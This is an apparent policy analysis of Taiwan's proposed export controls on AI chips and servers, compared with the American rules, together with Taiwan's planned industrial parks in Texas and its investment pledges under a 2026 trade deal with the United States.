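Global Times cited a report in Taiwan's United Daily News in which industry insiders said the ban was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs". They are surely right, because companies would have to classify their products, check buyers more carefully and wait for permits. A compliance department would take up a larger share of a small distributor's revenue than of a large manufacturer's billions of dollars in sales.

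American rules already impose much of this burden. In December, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were assessing how new American licence requirements would affect their supply chains and delivery times, according to 商傳媒. Despite the orders it had held back, Gigabyte said overall demand had not weakened. Pegatron, another manufacturer, expected its server business to keep growing in 2027. For these companies, the controls had so far caused delays and extra work more than a collapse in sales.

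The extra cost of Taiwanese controls to exporters would depend largely on how closely they matched the American ones. If both governments used the same threshold and asked for the same evidence about the buyer, an exporter could use most of one application for the other. If Taiwan set a different threshold, the exporter would have to check every product against both and might need a permit from one government for a server that the other didn't control. Companies that dislike new controls may therefore still want Taiwan to copy the American ones, even if they don't care about the trade agreement.

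The Business Times reported that Taiwan's leaders were also uneasy about restricting the industry. According to Tom's Hardware, the government had previously been reluctant to match all of the American curbs. Kung's phrase "some of our measures" is consistent with that reluctance.

A control that matched the American one would block few lawful sales, because Taiwanese companies already need Washington's permission to sell such hardware to China. The leaders are more likely uneasy about what could come later. Once Taiwan has a permit system for AI servers, Washington could ask Taiwan to extend it to more products or countries, and each extension would affect more legitimate business.

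Without the controls, the industry would still be exposed to American enforcement, as Nvidia's December review of its Taiwanese shipments showed. If Taiwanese officials caught more diversion themselves, American customers and regulators might have less reason to suspect every shipment from the island.

Domingo Yang of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-backed think tank in Taiwan, told the broadcaster TaiwanPlus that the controls could create opportunities for Taiwanese firms in trusted supply chains that exclude China. Liu Meng-chun of the Chung-Hua Institution said in December that technology companies increasingly compete over security rules as well as tariffs, and that compliance is becoming a condition for entering markets.

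Stricter controls are more likely to help Taiwan keep its existing AI server business than to win it much more. American cloud companies have good reason to prefer suppliers that are unlikely to be caught up in a smuggling case, but Taiwanese firms already dominate the assembly of AI servers for these customers. After the November hearing, the ministry described its aim in similar terms, as consolidating Taiwan's key position in the global trusted supply chain.

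## How closely Taiwan's rules would match Washington's

Kung promised in October that "some" of Taiwan's measures would correspond to American ones. Taiwan could, for example, require permits for nearly the same chips as Washington but apply its controls to a very different set of countries. The American rules go well beyond a ban on sales to China, and they changed while Taiwan was still drafting its own.

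### How the American chip rules work

The US Commerce Department sets its export controls in the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter of AI chips first calculates each chip's total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips usually process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the length makes the results comparable.

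Since October 2023 the regulations have controlled chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also control data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without this second test, a designer could avoid the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A separate category covers some weaker data-centre chips, and the regulations also cover computers that contain controlled chips.

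The exporter then must determine whether American law applies to a machine that never enters the United States. The Foreign Direct Product Rule normally depends on both how goods were made and where they are going. But for advanced chips it covers every destination, and the Commerce Department kept it that way in November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A server that a Taiwanese company builds around Nvidia chips is therefore subject to American export law even if it goes to Germany.

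Not every sale subject to American law needs a licence. The United States requires one for advanced chips going to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to two other groups of countries that include much of the Middle East. It also requires one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. The Commerce Department issued a rule to that effect on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra, the same day that Taiwan and the United States signed the January memorandum. Under the rule, officials decide case by case whether to license sales of chips that fall below both limits given by TrendForce, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000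 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's published figures imply that the B300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, far above the threshold, so the department would normally refuse a licence to send one to China.

American policy already allowed some sales of powerful AI chips to China when AIT and TECRO signed the trade agreement in February. Taiwan promised to align with a licensing system under which Washington can approve sales as well as block them.

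### The licence requirement of November 2026

The United States extended these rules on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the department takes comments. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which advanced chips need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason.

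Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) suggests this could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand. Taiwanese server makers might lose some orders from local operators but gain some from American cloud companies, which are already among their largest customers.

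The rule also addresses how Chinese companies can get around the controls without smuggling, by renting time on AI chips in another country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, either at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s, or no more than about 330 B300s (42 servers with eight chips each). If the 74 servers in the Keelung case had eight chips each, they would easily have exceeded the threshold in a single data centre.

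Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. The department exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

A third change affects TSMC more directly. Manufacturers of advanced logic chips must presume that a customer's design is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. This is the measure that 商傳媒 described as a draft. Whether it applies depends on where the chip's designer is located or headquartered. The places affected include China and the five newly added countries.

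The department also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. Because the licence requirement covers transfers within a country as well as exports, adding Taiwan to the list could require TSMC to get American approval before delivering chips to a server factory in Taiwan. Washington would be very reluctant to do this, since it would disrupt supplies to American companies, but Taiwan's government can hardly ignore the possibility.

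This threat gives Taiwan a reason to match American controls even if its legislature rejects the trade deal. It came a month after Kung's October announcement, so it cannot explain that decision, but it could still influence the final design of Taiwan's rules.

### Seven points of comparison

| | United States, December 2026 | Taiwan now | What Taiwan has proposed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goods** | chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, some weaker data-centre chips, and computers containing them | at least some AI chips and servers are missing from the controlled-goods list | add AI servers and advanced chips, probably above a performance threshold |
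| **Destinations** | arms-embargoed countries, Macau, two other groups and five countries with a high diversion risk | permits for listed goods everywhere, but criminal penalties only for restricted regions, which for chips do not include China | criminal penalties for sending restricted AI hardware to China |
| **Buyers** | the Entity List, plus any company with a parent headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | its own list of named buyers | regular consultation about the American lists |
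| **Goods made abroad** | the Foreign Direct Product Rule, worldwide for advanced chips | no equivalent | alignment with the American rule, without details |
| **Catch-all controls** | weapons, certain military uses and large-scale computing for Chinese companies | mainly weapons of mass destruction | legal reforms to cover wider national security grounds |
| **Intangible technology** | controlled software and know-how, however the exporter transfers them | weak controls | legal reforms |
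| **Penalties** | up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation | up to five years in prison or a fine of NT$3 million for restricted regions, and administrative penalties elsewhere | the five-year maximum for AI hardware sent to China; some legislators want more |

Taiwan's proposals are most specific on goods, destinations and penalties, and the smuggling cases alone could explain the proposals in all three areas. The trade agreement's influence is clearest in the proposals on goods made abroad, catch-all controls and intangible technology, which the smuggling cases explain much less well. But Taiwan has offered little on these subjects beyond the agreement's general promises.

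### Goods and destinations

Taiwan could copy the American performance threshold most easily, because it is only a number, but an exact copy would make Taiwan's controls stricter than the American ones for ordinary trade. The 4,800 threshold is low enough to cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. An exporter can send that card from the United States to Germany without a licence, because Germany is not a destination of concern. Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, a listed product needs a permit for every destination, so sending the same card from Taiwan to Germany would require one.

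Taiwan could avoid this by creating a separate list for China, as Lin suggested at the November hearing. It already has a list of high-tech goods for Russia and Belarus, introduced in response to the war in Ukraine, according to a January 2026 newsletter from the accounting firm EY. A list for China could cover everything above 4,800 without restricting a gaming card bound for Germany. But a smuggler could declare Malaysia as the destination and need no permit.

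In November 2025, as part of its yearly revision of export controls, the ministry proposed adding 18 items in three categories: advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers, Taipei Times reported. The categories did not include advanced chips or AI servers, although the United States had by then controlled exports of AI chips for three years.

The destinations would be harder to match. The trade agreement calls for Taiwan to prevent diversion to four covered nations, while the American licence requirement for advanced chips applies to dozens of countries. IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities*, a 2024 summary of Taiwan's controls, mentions eight destinations: the five restricted for chips, plus Russia, Belarus and China. China is included because of the controls on wafer-making equipment.

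If Taiwan listed AI servers under its ordinary system and named only China as a new restricted region, it would require permits for more destinations than the United States does but impose criminal penalties for far fewer. For example, a company would need a Taiwanese permit to send a server to France, but not an American licence.

### Buyers, uses and know-how

Taiwan's trade regulator added 265 organisations to its list of buyers in June 2026 and removed 13, TrendForce reported. The additions were in countries including China, Russia, Iran, Mexico and Turkey. The list also includes Huawei affiliates in Japan, Russia and Germany, according to Timewell, a Japanese company that advises on export controls.

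The American rule for AI chips depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, not on a list of named companies. It covers a Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary as soon as the subsidiary is registered. To get the same result, Taiwan would have to keep finding and naming new subsidiaries or adopt its own headquarters test. A headquarters test would close a much larger gap than copying the Entity List, and officials would not have to judge each American designation separately.

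Taiwan's list also has a narrower purpose. According to OpenSanctions, which compiles such lists, it covers organisations that raise concerns about weapons of mass destruction or related military uses. The American data centre rule covers a Chinese company that wants to train a commercial chatbot, because the department thinks the same computing power could support military or intelligence work. Taiwan would probably need the broader catch-all control that the trade agreement calls for to treat such a customer the same way.

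Taiwan's strongest laws on intangible technology protect its owners from theft. Unlike export controls, they do not stop an owner such as TSMC from choosing to share its technology with a Chinese customer. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's proprietary data. The laws also cover theft that benefits an American competitor. In November 2025 prosecutors raided the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking trade secrets to Intel.

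To keep know-how in Taiwan, the KMT proposed in February that exports of advanced chip technology require legislative approval (Focus Taiwan, *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports*, 2026). This is also an export control on intangible technology, but presumably not the kind Washington had in mind. If it covered all destinations, it could slow the transfer of TSMC's methods to its factories in Arizona.

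### Penalties

The maximum sentence is 20 years in the United States and five in Taiwan. The gap matters less than its size suggests because the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so American prosecutors may never get a Taiwanese smuggler into court. For a smuggler with no plans to travel, the five-year sentence may be the stronger deterrent because Taiwanese prosecutors can obtain it.

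American regulators can impose an administrative fine of twice the value of a transaction, which removes the profit even from a large deal. Taiwan's maximum fine is fixed and too small to do that, and only the legislature can raise it.

### What a Taiwanese Foreign Direct Product Rule could mean

Chuang reported in early November 2026 that the ministry plans to align local regulations with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The rule's legal basis is the use of American technology, so it is unclear how Taiwan would adapt it.

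The simplest version of Taiwan's rules would make existing official advice legally binding. In May, after the first detentions, Taiwan's trade regulator said that American controls apply to companies outside the United States and that Taiwanese businesses should comply with them, the Central News Agency reported. Taiwan could require anyone exporting an AI server to show either an American licence or evidence that none is needed, and could refuse a permit to those who show neither. It would not need to claim authority outside its borders, and its controls would automatically follow changes in the American ones.

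But that version would in effect let American officials decide what is legal to export from Taiwan. A defendant in a criminal trial could also argue that a Taiwanese citizen should not go to prison because of a foreign regulation that the ministry never published and that even American lawyers find hard to interpret. The ministry could reduce this problem by publishing its own thresholds and destinations and using the American licence only as evidence in permit decisions.

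Taiwan could instead extend its controls to Taiwanese companies' factories abroad. American law already covers the AI servers built there, so the extension would add few new restrictions and would mainly give Taiwan the power to prosecute. Under Article 7 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, Taiwanese law applies to most crimes that citizens commit entirely abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years. The export offence in the Foreign Trade Act has a maximum of five years and no such minimum. A Taiwanese manager who diverted servers from a Malaysian warehouse to China could therefore escape prosecution in Taiwan even after the ministry lists the servers.

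A literal copy of the American rule, covering goods made with Taiwanese technology, would in theory give Taiwan real leverage, because almost every advanced AI chip depends on TSMC's manufacturing methods. But for AI servers it would add almost nothing to the American rule, and Taiwan would risk disputes with friendly governments over goods made in their countries.

The requirement to show an American licence is the most practical of these versions. Existing law probably allows it, and it would give Washington much of what it wants without a confrontation over jurisdiction.

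The United States was pressing Taiwan for closer alignment before the trade agreement. Taipei Times reported that President Lai pledged in 2025 to address unspecified American concerns about Taiwan's export controls. The agreement turned that general pledge into a specific promise about the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

### One server and three buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese distributor could sell a server with eight B300 chips to an unlisted company in Shanghai, to Huawei in China, or to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia. In the table, "after the plan" assumes that the ministry lists the server and names China as a restricted region for it.

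| | Company in Shanghai | Huawei in China | Data centre in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licence | required, normally refused | required, normally refused | required since 19 November 2026 |
| Taiwanese permit now | only if the server is listed | required | only if the server is listed |
| Taiwanese permit after the plan | required | required | required |
| Crime under the Foreign Trade Act now | no | no | no |
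| Crime under the Act after the plan | yes, if there is no permit | yes, if there is no permit | no, unless the server is really going to China |

The plan would make the largest difference to the sale in Shanghai. The distributor currently needs permission from Washington but perhaps not from Taipei. If it ships the server without US permission, the US Department of Justice can bring charges but may be unable to arrest anyone, and Taiwanese prosecutors would have to find some other offence, as they did in the Keelung case. Under the plan, the distributor would need approval from both governments, and Taiwanese prosecutors could charge it for exporting without a permit.

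Shipments to Huawei already need two approvals, because Taiwanese companies must get permission before they ship to any buyer on Taiwan's list. Companies that ship without permission now face a fine or trading suspension, and under the plan they could face prison. That would apply only if the server was going to China, so a distributor that sent the same server to a listed Huawei affiliate in Germany without a permit would still face only administrative penalties in Taiwan.

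The distributor in the Malaysian sale would generally have needed no American licence for a Malaysian-owned customer a month before the November rule. It now needs one, and under Taiwan's plan it would also need a Taiwanese permit. But Taiwan would treat an unauthorised sale as an administrative matter, while the United States could treat it as a crime.

American licensing would depend on who owned the Malaysian data centre. If an American cloud company owned it, the sale could go ahead without a licence, provided the exporter met the reporting requirements. If a Chinese company owned it, the United States would apply its rules for Chinese buyers. Taiwan's distributor would need the same permit in all these cases, and Taiwanese officials would have to investigate the owner themselves.

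The data centre might also buy the server in good faith for local customers and later rent it to a company in Beijing. If the rental provided enough computing power, the operator would need an American licence to continue. The Foreign Trade Act forbids changing the declared use or user without permission, so Taiwan could penalise a Taiwanese distributor that took part in the change. It would have little power over a Malaysian operator that changed its plans alone.

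### When Washington approves a sale to China

Nvidia's H200 is a test case for what Taiwan would do when the United States loosens its controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes it as Nvidia's second-best AI chip at the time of Trump's announcement. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 is well above the level at which US controls begin but below the limit for case-by-case approval. TSMC makes the chip, so Taiwan could in principle stop a sale that Washington had licensed.

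The trade agreement probably leaves Taiwan free to keep a stricter rule, and the ministry could refuse a permit on national security grounds under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act. The ministry would have a good argument, since China's armed forces threaten Taiwan more directly than they threaten the United States.

The chips' route would complicate a refusal by Taiwan. As issued in January, the American rule requires independent testing in the United States before the chips go to China, and Washington collects its 25% of their value through an import duty. A licensed H200 would therefore go from Taiwan to the United States first. Taiwan could stop it only by considering the final user, which exporters must declare truthfully for listed goods, as well as the first destination. It would then be blocking a shipment to its most important partner and denying the American government the duty it expected.

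Taiwan is very unlikely to do that while its own tariffs are under negotiation. After the dispute with South Africa, its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests. Quietly delaying a few permits seems more likely than openly refusing them.

Washington can also loosen a control without removing it from the regulations. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. When AIT and TECRO signed the trade agreement, the American regulations still contained controls that Washington had said it would not enforce, so Taiwan could not have worked out from the text alone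 which controls to match.

The choice of threshold would affect how Taiwan could handle these cases. If Taiwan controlled only chips above the 21,000 limit, the ones Washington normally refuses to license for China, it would never have to decide on H200 sales that Washington had licensed. But exporting H200s to China without an American licence would remain legal under the Foreign Trade Act. With a threshold of 4,800, Taiwan could grant permits for the sales Washington had approved and prosecute the rest.

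## The planned industrial parks in the United States

In the October interview in which he announced the export controls, Kung also said that Taiwan would develop industrial parks in the United States, starting in Texas. Both 2026 agreements call for such parks. The trade agreement sets out what each side must do to help create them, and the January memorandum contains the sums of money.

### What Taiwan promised

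Article 6.1(7) of the agreement between AIT and TECRO requires Taiwan to collaborate with American authorities on "one or more science and industrial parks" in the United States. The clause sets no size, budget or deadline, so one small park would satisfy it. It lists training and joint research as activities for the parks but allows others, so the parks could include the factories Kung has in mind. Taiwan must also help its investors get administrative and regulatory approvals.

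Unlike the article on export controls, the one on industrial parks also places a duty on the United States, which must work with local authorities "in seeking" land, infrastructure support and tax advantages for the parks. Washington could hardly promise more, because state and local governments control much of what an investor needs. TSMC, for example, has applied for a limit on the school property taxes it would pay on a possible new campus in Texas. The local school district and the governor must both approve the limit, the Taiwanese news site 短新聞 reported.

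Two broader clauses require Taiwan to facilitate investment in the United States that creates jobs, and investment in high-technology manufacturing such as AI, semiconductors and advanced electronics. Neither includes an amount.

Under the memorandum, Taiwanese chip and technology companies will make new direct investments of at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. Taiwan will also provide credit guarantees of at least $250 billion to help its companies invest more. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, describes the guarantees as support for industrial clusters as well as the chip supply chain, so suppliers in the parks could presumably use them.

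NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026) adds the two amounts together in its headline, but they measure different things. The first is money that private companies would spend, which Taiwan's government cannot simply order them to do. The second is credit that Taiwan would guarantee.

### How a credit guarantee works

A credit guarantee is a promise to cover some or all of a lender's loss if a borrower fails to repay. The lender provides the money, the borrower owes it back, and the guarantor pays only after a default.

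Suppose a Taiwanese company that makes cooling parts borrows $100 million from a bank to build a factory in Texas, and Taiwan guarantees 80% of any loss (these figures are invented). The company repays $40 million and then goes bankrupt, still owing $60 million. The bank sells the factory for $20 million and is left with a $40 million loss. Taiwan pays the bank $32 million, and the bank bears the other $8 million. If the company had repaid the whole loan, Taiwan would have paid nothing.

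The guarantee helps the company even if the bank never claims on it, because a bank that bears only a fifth of any loss will lend more readily and at a lower interest rate. This matters most to a small supplier with no record in the United States.

Taiwan would pay lenders only if borrowers defaulted, so it has not promised to pay the United States $250 billion. The total would depend on how many borrowers defaulted. If Taiwan fully guaranteed $250 billion of loans, borrowers defaulted on 2% of that amount, and lenders recovered half of the defaulted amount, Taiwan would pay $2.5 billion.

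Taiwan still faces a risk because many of the borrowers would sell to the same few customers. A slump in AI spending could make many borrowers default together. With defaults at 20% instead of 2%, the cost in the same calculation would be $25 billion.

### The October plan

Kung told Bloomberg that the parks would help smaller companies that supply TSMC and AI server makers such as Foxconn to set up in the United States. He said Taiwan was planning more than one site, starting with a complex in Texas. His ministry estimated that each park would cost $2 billion to $4 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan planning US industrial parks with private funding, government aid* (2026).

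Large manufacturers can manage without a park. A Foxconn affiliate bought buildings in Houston for $142 million in 2025, and Foxconn is now spending $71.9 million to expand AI server production there, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026) reports that Wiwynn, another Taiwanese server maker, has opened a factory in Socorro, Texas. A company that makes one component for those servers would find it much harder to buy land, negotiate with a county and arrange visas for its engineers. In a park, many small companies could share that work.

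Texas is a sensible place to start because many of the likely customers are already there. Eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion in factory purchases and investment plans in the state since January 2024. That is nearly half of their commitments to American factory sites (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*).

TSMC's American factories are in Arizona, and its possible Texas campus would not start commercial production until 2031. In its first years, a Texas park would therefore probably serve server makers more than TSMC.

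### Who would pay

Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Taiwan was raising at least $4 billion for the Texas park. The money was to come through the Taiwan Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (TEEMA), an industry group. The ministry said the same day that private businesses would provide the funding and the government would offer assistance.

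The two accounts of who pays are consistent if "Taiwan" means Taiwanese companies raising money through their association. The ministry is also the better source on what the government intends to pay.

The amounts are harder to reconcile, because Bloomberg's figure for Texas, "at least $4 billion", equals or exceeds the top of the ministry's range. Texas could be the most expensive park, or Bloomberg could be including costs that the ministry left out. In either case, the sum probably covers land, buildings and utilities more than the tenants' machinery, because TSMC expects equipment alone to account for about $14 billion of the $22.6 billion cost of its possible Texas campus.

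Private investors would lose money if a park failed to attract tenants. Taiwan's government would guarantee loans for suppliers and help in dealing with federal and local officials on matters such as visas and land. Taiwanese taxpayers would share the loss if a tenant defaulted on a guaranteed loan, even though their government had not paid for the park.

TEEMA's job is to plan the parks and recruit companies to invest in them. Its leader, Young Liu, also chairs Foxconn, which would benefit from having more suppliers near its American factories. Liu has described the parks as a way for small and medium-sized companies to enter foreign markets and build ties with local companies and government agencies. Kung said American firms and local workers could also join the supply chain in Texas.

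### What was settled by December

In June, Liu said the plans for Arizona and Texas would become clear at the end of 2026 at the earliest, and that TEEMA aimed to carry them out within a year (中央社, 2026, *劉揚偉：TEEMA科學園區招商3大產業 美國最快年底明朗*). The schedule was much the same in September, when TEEMA was to finish its plans for both states by the end of the year and then begin seeking investment (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan firms keen on investing in US manufacturing*).

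| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Where? | Texas first, with Arizona also under consideration |
| Has anyone secured land? | yes in Texas, according to Bloomberg, but the ministry gave no details |
| What about visas? | a promise of government help, but apparently no special arrangement |
| Who are the tenants? | smaller suppliers to TSMC and server makers, but apparently no named companies |
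| When would the first park open? | no date |

TEEMA has made more visible progress in Poland. In June it chose a 150-hectare site at Miękinia for suppliers of AI servers and electric vehicles. The Polish government has put NT$3.2 billion (about $100 million) into infrastructure there, and construction is due to start by the end of 2026, 三立新聞網 reported. TEEMA is also planning a park in the Mexican state of Sonora, whose officials have offered visa and policy support (Tu, 2026, *TEEMA advances Mexico science park plan*). Liu has named India as another possible location.

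TEEMA evidently has its own reasons to build abroad, since Taiwan did not promise the United States the parks in Poland, Mexico or India. It might well have chosen Texas without a trade deal, because its members' customers are expanding there. The Polish park also has official support, as Taiwan's economy ministry promised to seek the best possible tax rate for it. The American deal adds a very large pledge of guarantees and a commitment from Washington to help look for land and tax advantages.

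### How the investment compares with the pledges

TSMC alone plans to invest more than the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies are supposed to invest directly. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought its planned total to $265 billion, according to *Taiwanese companies plan to invest another US$20bn in US amid AI boom* (Blanchard, 2026). However, the American fact sheet calls for "new" investment, and TSMC had announced the other $165 billion before the two sides signed the memorandum.

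Other companies have promised much less than TSMC. Twenty firms that attended the SelectUSA Investment Summit, a US government event for foreign investors, pledged $35 billion in May. In September, Kung announced that companies other than TSMC were planning to invest a further $20 billion. Most of it would come from chip companies, their suppliers and businesses related to AI servers, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

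If the $35 billion includes no TSMC money, the announcements since January come to $155 billion, or 62% of the pledge. If TSMC's earlier plans also count, the total is $320 billion, well above the pledge. Washington and Taipei could therefore agree on the amounts but disagree about whether Taiwan has kept its promise.

| Item | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct investment in the January memorandum | at least $250 billion | promised |
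| TSMC in Arizona | $265 billion, including $100 billion added in July | planned, with some factories built |
| Firms at SelectUSA in May | $35 billion | pledged |
| Companies other than TSMC, September | $20 billion | planned |
| TSMC's possible Texas campus | $22.6 billion | under consideration |
| Each industrial park | $2 billion to $4 billion | planned |
| Eight electronics makers in Texas since January 2024 | about $2.9 billion | disclosed purchases and plans |

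The rows overlap, so they should not be added together. The $20 billion is also less certain than it looks, because it came from a ministry assessment of which companies might want to invest more. Kung did not name any of those companies.

Disclosed commitments are much smaller than the pledges. If $2.9 billion is nearly half of what the eight electronics makers have committed to American factory sites, their total is about $6 billion. That is roughly a tenth of the $55 billion announced in May and September, although the pledges cover more companies and probably a longer period.

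TSMC's Texas campus could add a large amount, but TSMC has not decided to build it. The company told Texas that tax relief worth about $354 million would be a decisive factor and that it was also considering new land near its Arizona site. The school district expected to hold a public hearing on 10 December. If the project goes ahead, construction would begin in 2027, and most of the equipment spending would come in 2030.

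American and Taiwanese officials gave different reasons for the September announcement. On the day Kung announced the $20 billion, Lutnick told CNBC he expected Taiwan to announce $20 billion to $30 billion of investment as part of the trade deal. Kung attributed the interest to "extremely lively" orders for AI and chips. He also cited an industry forecast that global semiconductor revenue would reach $2 trillion by 2030, double the earlier estimate for that year.

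Both explanations are plausible. The companies need more capacity somewhere, and cloud providers increasingly want production in North America, as Yu reported. The deal's duty-free import quotas give chipmakers another reason to choose the United States, but they do not directly explain why a maker of server parts would move.

### The debate over moving production abroad

Taiwan's chip industry depends on having hundreds of specialised companies close together. TSMC can build a factory in Arizona and still rely on suppliers in Taiwan, and that reliance gives it a reason to keep expanding at home. If those suppliers also move, the next American factory becomes cheaper and easier to run. By this argument, a $4 billion park could shift more of the industry to the United States than one would expect from its price.

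American officials want the industry to move to the United States. Lutnick said in January that he expected TSMC to double its presence there and the industry to build "giant semiconductor industrial parks", NTD reported. USTR's fact sheet presents the parks and clusters as a way to raise American high-tech output substantially.

A Texas park could also strengthen TSMC's competitors. Samsung aims to begin mass production of advanced chips in Taylor, in central Texas, in 2027. Tesla and SpaceX plan a very large chip plant, Terafab, one county away from TSMC's possible site. Taiwanese suppliers that moved to Texas to serve TSMC or Foxconn could also sell to these plants.

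Kung said on 2 July that American production was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan despite the expansion in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

Kung's prediction is probably right, but it does not address the main worry, which is that Taiwan could lose a large part of its industry. Lutnick's target was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States. If he achieved it, the remaining 60% would still be larger than the American share, as Kung predicted.

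A stronger reply is that Taiwan is also expanding at home. In June, work began on a park in Pingtung, in the far south. Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung breaks ground on Taiwan's 1st semiconductor supply chain park* (2026) describes it as the first in Taiwan for the semiconductor supply chain. In September, construction began on the Baipu Industrial Park in Kaohsiung, which President Lai said would strengthen the country's semiconductor ecosystem, according to Focus Taiwan's *New Kaohsiung industrial park to bolster semiconductor sector* (2026). TSMC plans a small site at Baipu to test suppliers' materials and equipment. If suppliers must still prove their products there, they have a reason to keep engineers in Taiwan.

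The government has also tried to reassure the public about research. In September, after reports that TSMC might build six more advanced factories in Texas, the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, said that TSMC's policy of keeping its research and development rooted in Taiwan would never change (三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026)). He also acknowledged that TSMC's board decides where it invests. Article 6.1(7) names research collaboration and training as activities for the American parks, which is in some tension with Wu's promise, although joint projects there need not involve TSMC's most important work.

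Some business leaders think Taiwan should stop trying to keep so much production at home. At an industry event in September, they called for a "made with Taiwan" model in response to AI demand and geopolitical pressure (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Taiwan the "most advanced epicenter" of electronics manufacturing when the Taiwanese company Wistron opened its first American factory in July (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan 'epicenter' of advanced electronics manufacturing* (2026)). On this view, Taiwanese companies can build abroad while Taiwan keeps the most valuable skills.

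While demand is growing this fast, the American parks will probably add to Taiwan's production more than they replace it. In a downturn, companies would have to choose which factories to cut. If a chip tariff were in force, a chipmaker that reduced its American capacity could lose some of its duty-free quota, so it might cut production in Taiwan first. Its suppliers would then have more reason to stay in Texas.

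### How the parks relate to the export controls

The parks and the export controls are separate commitments in the same trade deal. Neither Article 5.2, on export controls, nor Article 6.1, on investment, makes one a condition of the other, so Taiwan could legally carry out either one alone. Kung also treated them separately in September, when he discussed the parks as a way to help smaller companies expand and said the government might deal with server smuggling by amending the Foreign Trade Act or adding products to the controlled-goods list.

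The parks and the export controls could both affect how generously Washington treats Taiwan. The clause in the trade agreement that links tariff exceptions to Taiwan's security record covers only Section 5, so the parks, which are in Section 6, do not count toward those exceptions. But the January memorandum ties Taiwan's treatment in the chip tariff to its "high-tech strategic partnership" with the United States as well as its security alignment, and American officials could easily count the parks as part of that partnership. Taiwan might then hope that progress in Texas would make up for slow work on export controls, though the memorandum does not guarantee this.

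The export controls would also affect shipments to the parks. Once Taiwan adds advanced chips to its control list, a company shipping them from Taiwan to a server factory in Texas would need a Taiwanese permit.

Moving server assembly to Texas would leave Taiwan somewhat less to police, because finished servers would leave from American ports, where American customs officers can stop them. The parks would contribute little to that change. Their main tenants would be suppliers of parts and services, and companies such as Foxconn and Wiwynn are already assembling servers in Texas without them.

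## Other governments asked to control AI chips

Washington has also pressed other Asian governments to keep AI chips from reaching China. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with an export control clause in October 2025, three and a half months before Taiwan signed its own. Singapore appears to have no comparable agreement. If trade deals were the main cause of chip controls, Malaysia would likely have tightened its rules after signing, and Singapore would likely have done less.

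### Malaysia's promise

President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2(1) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to keep Malaysian companies from supplying what those controls block or otherwise weakening them (American Presidency Project, 2025).

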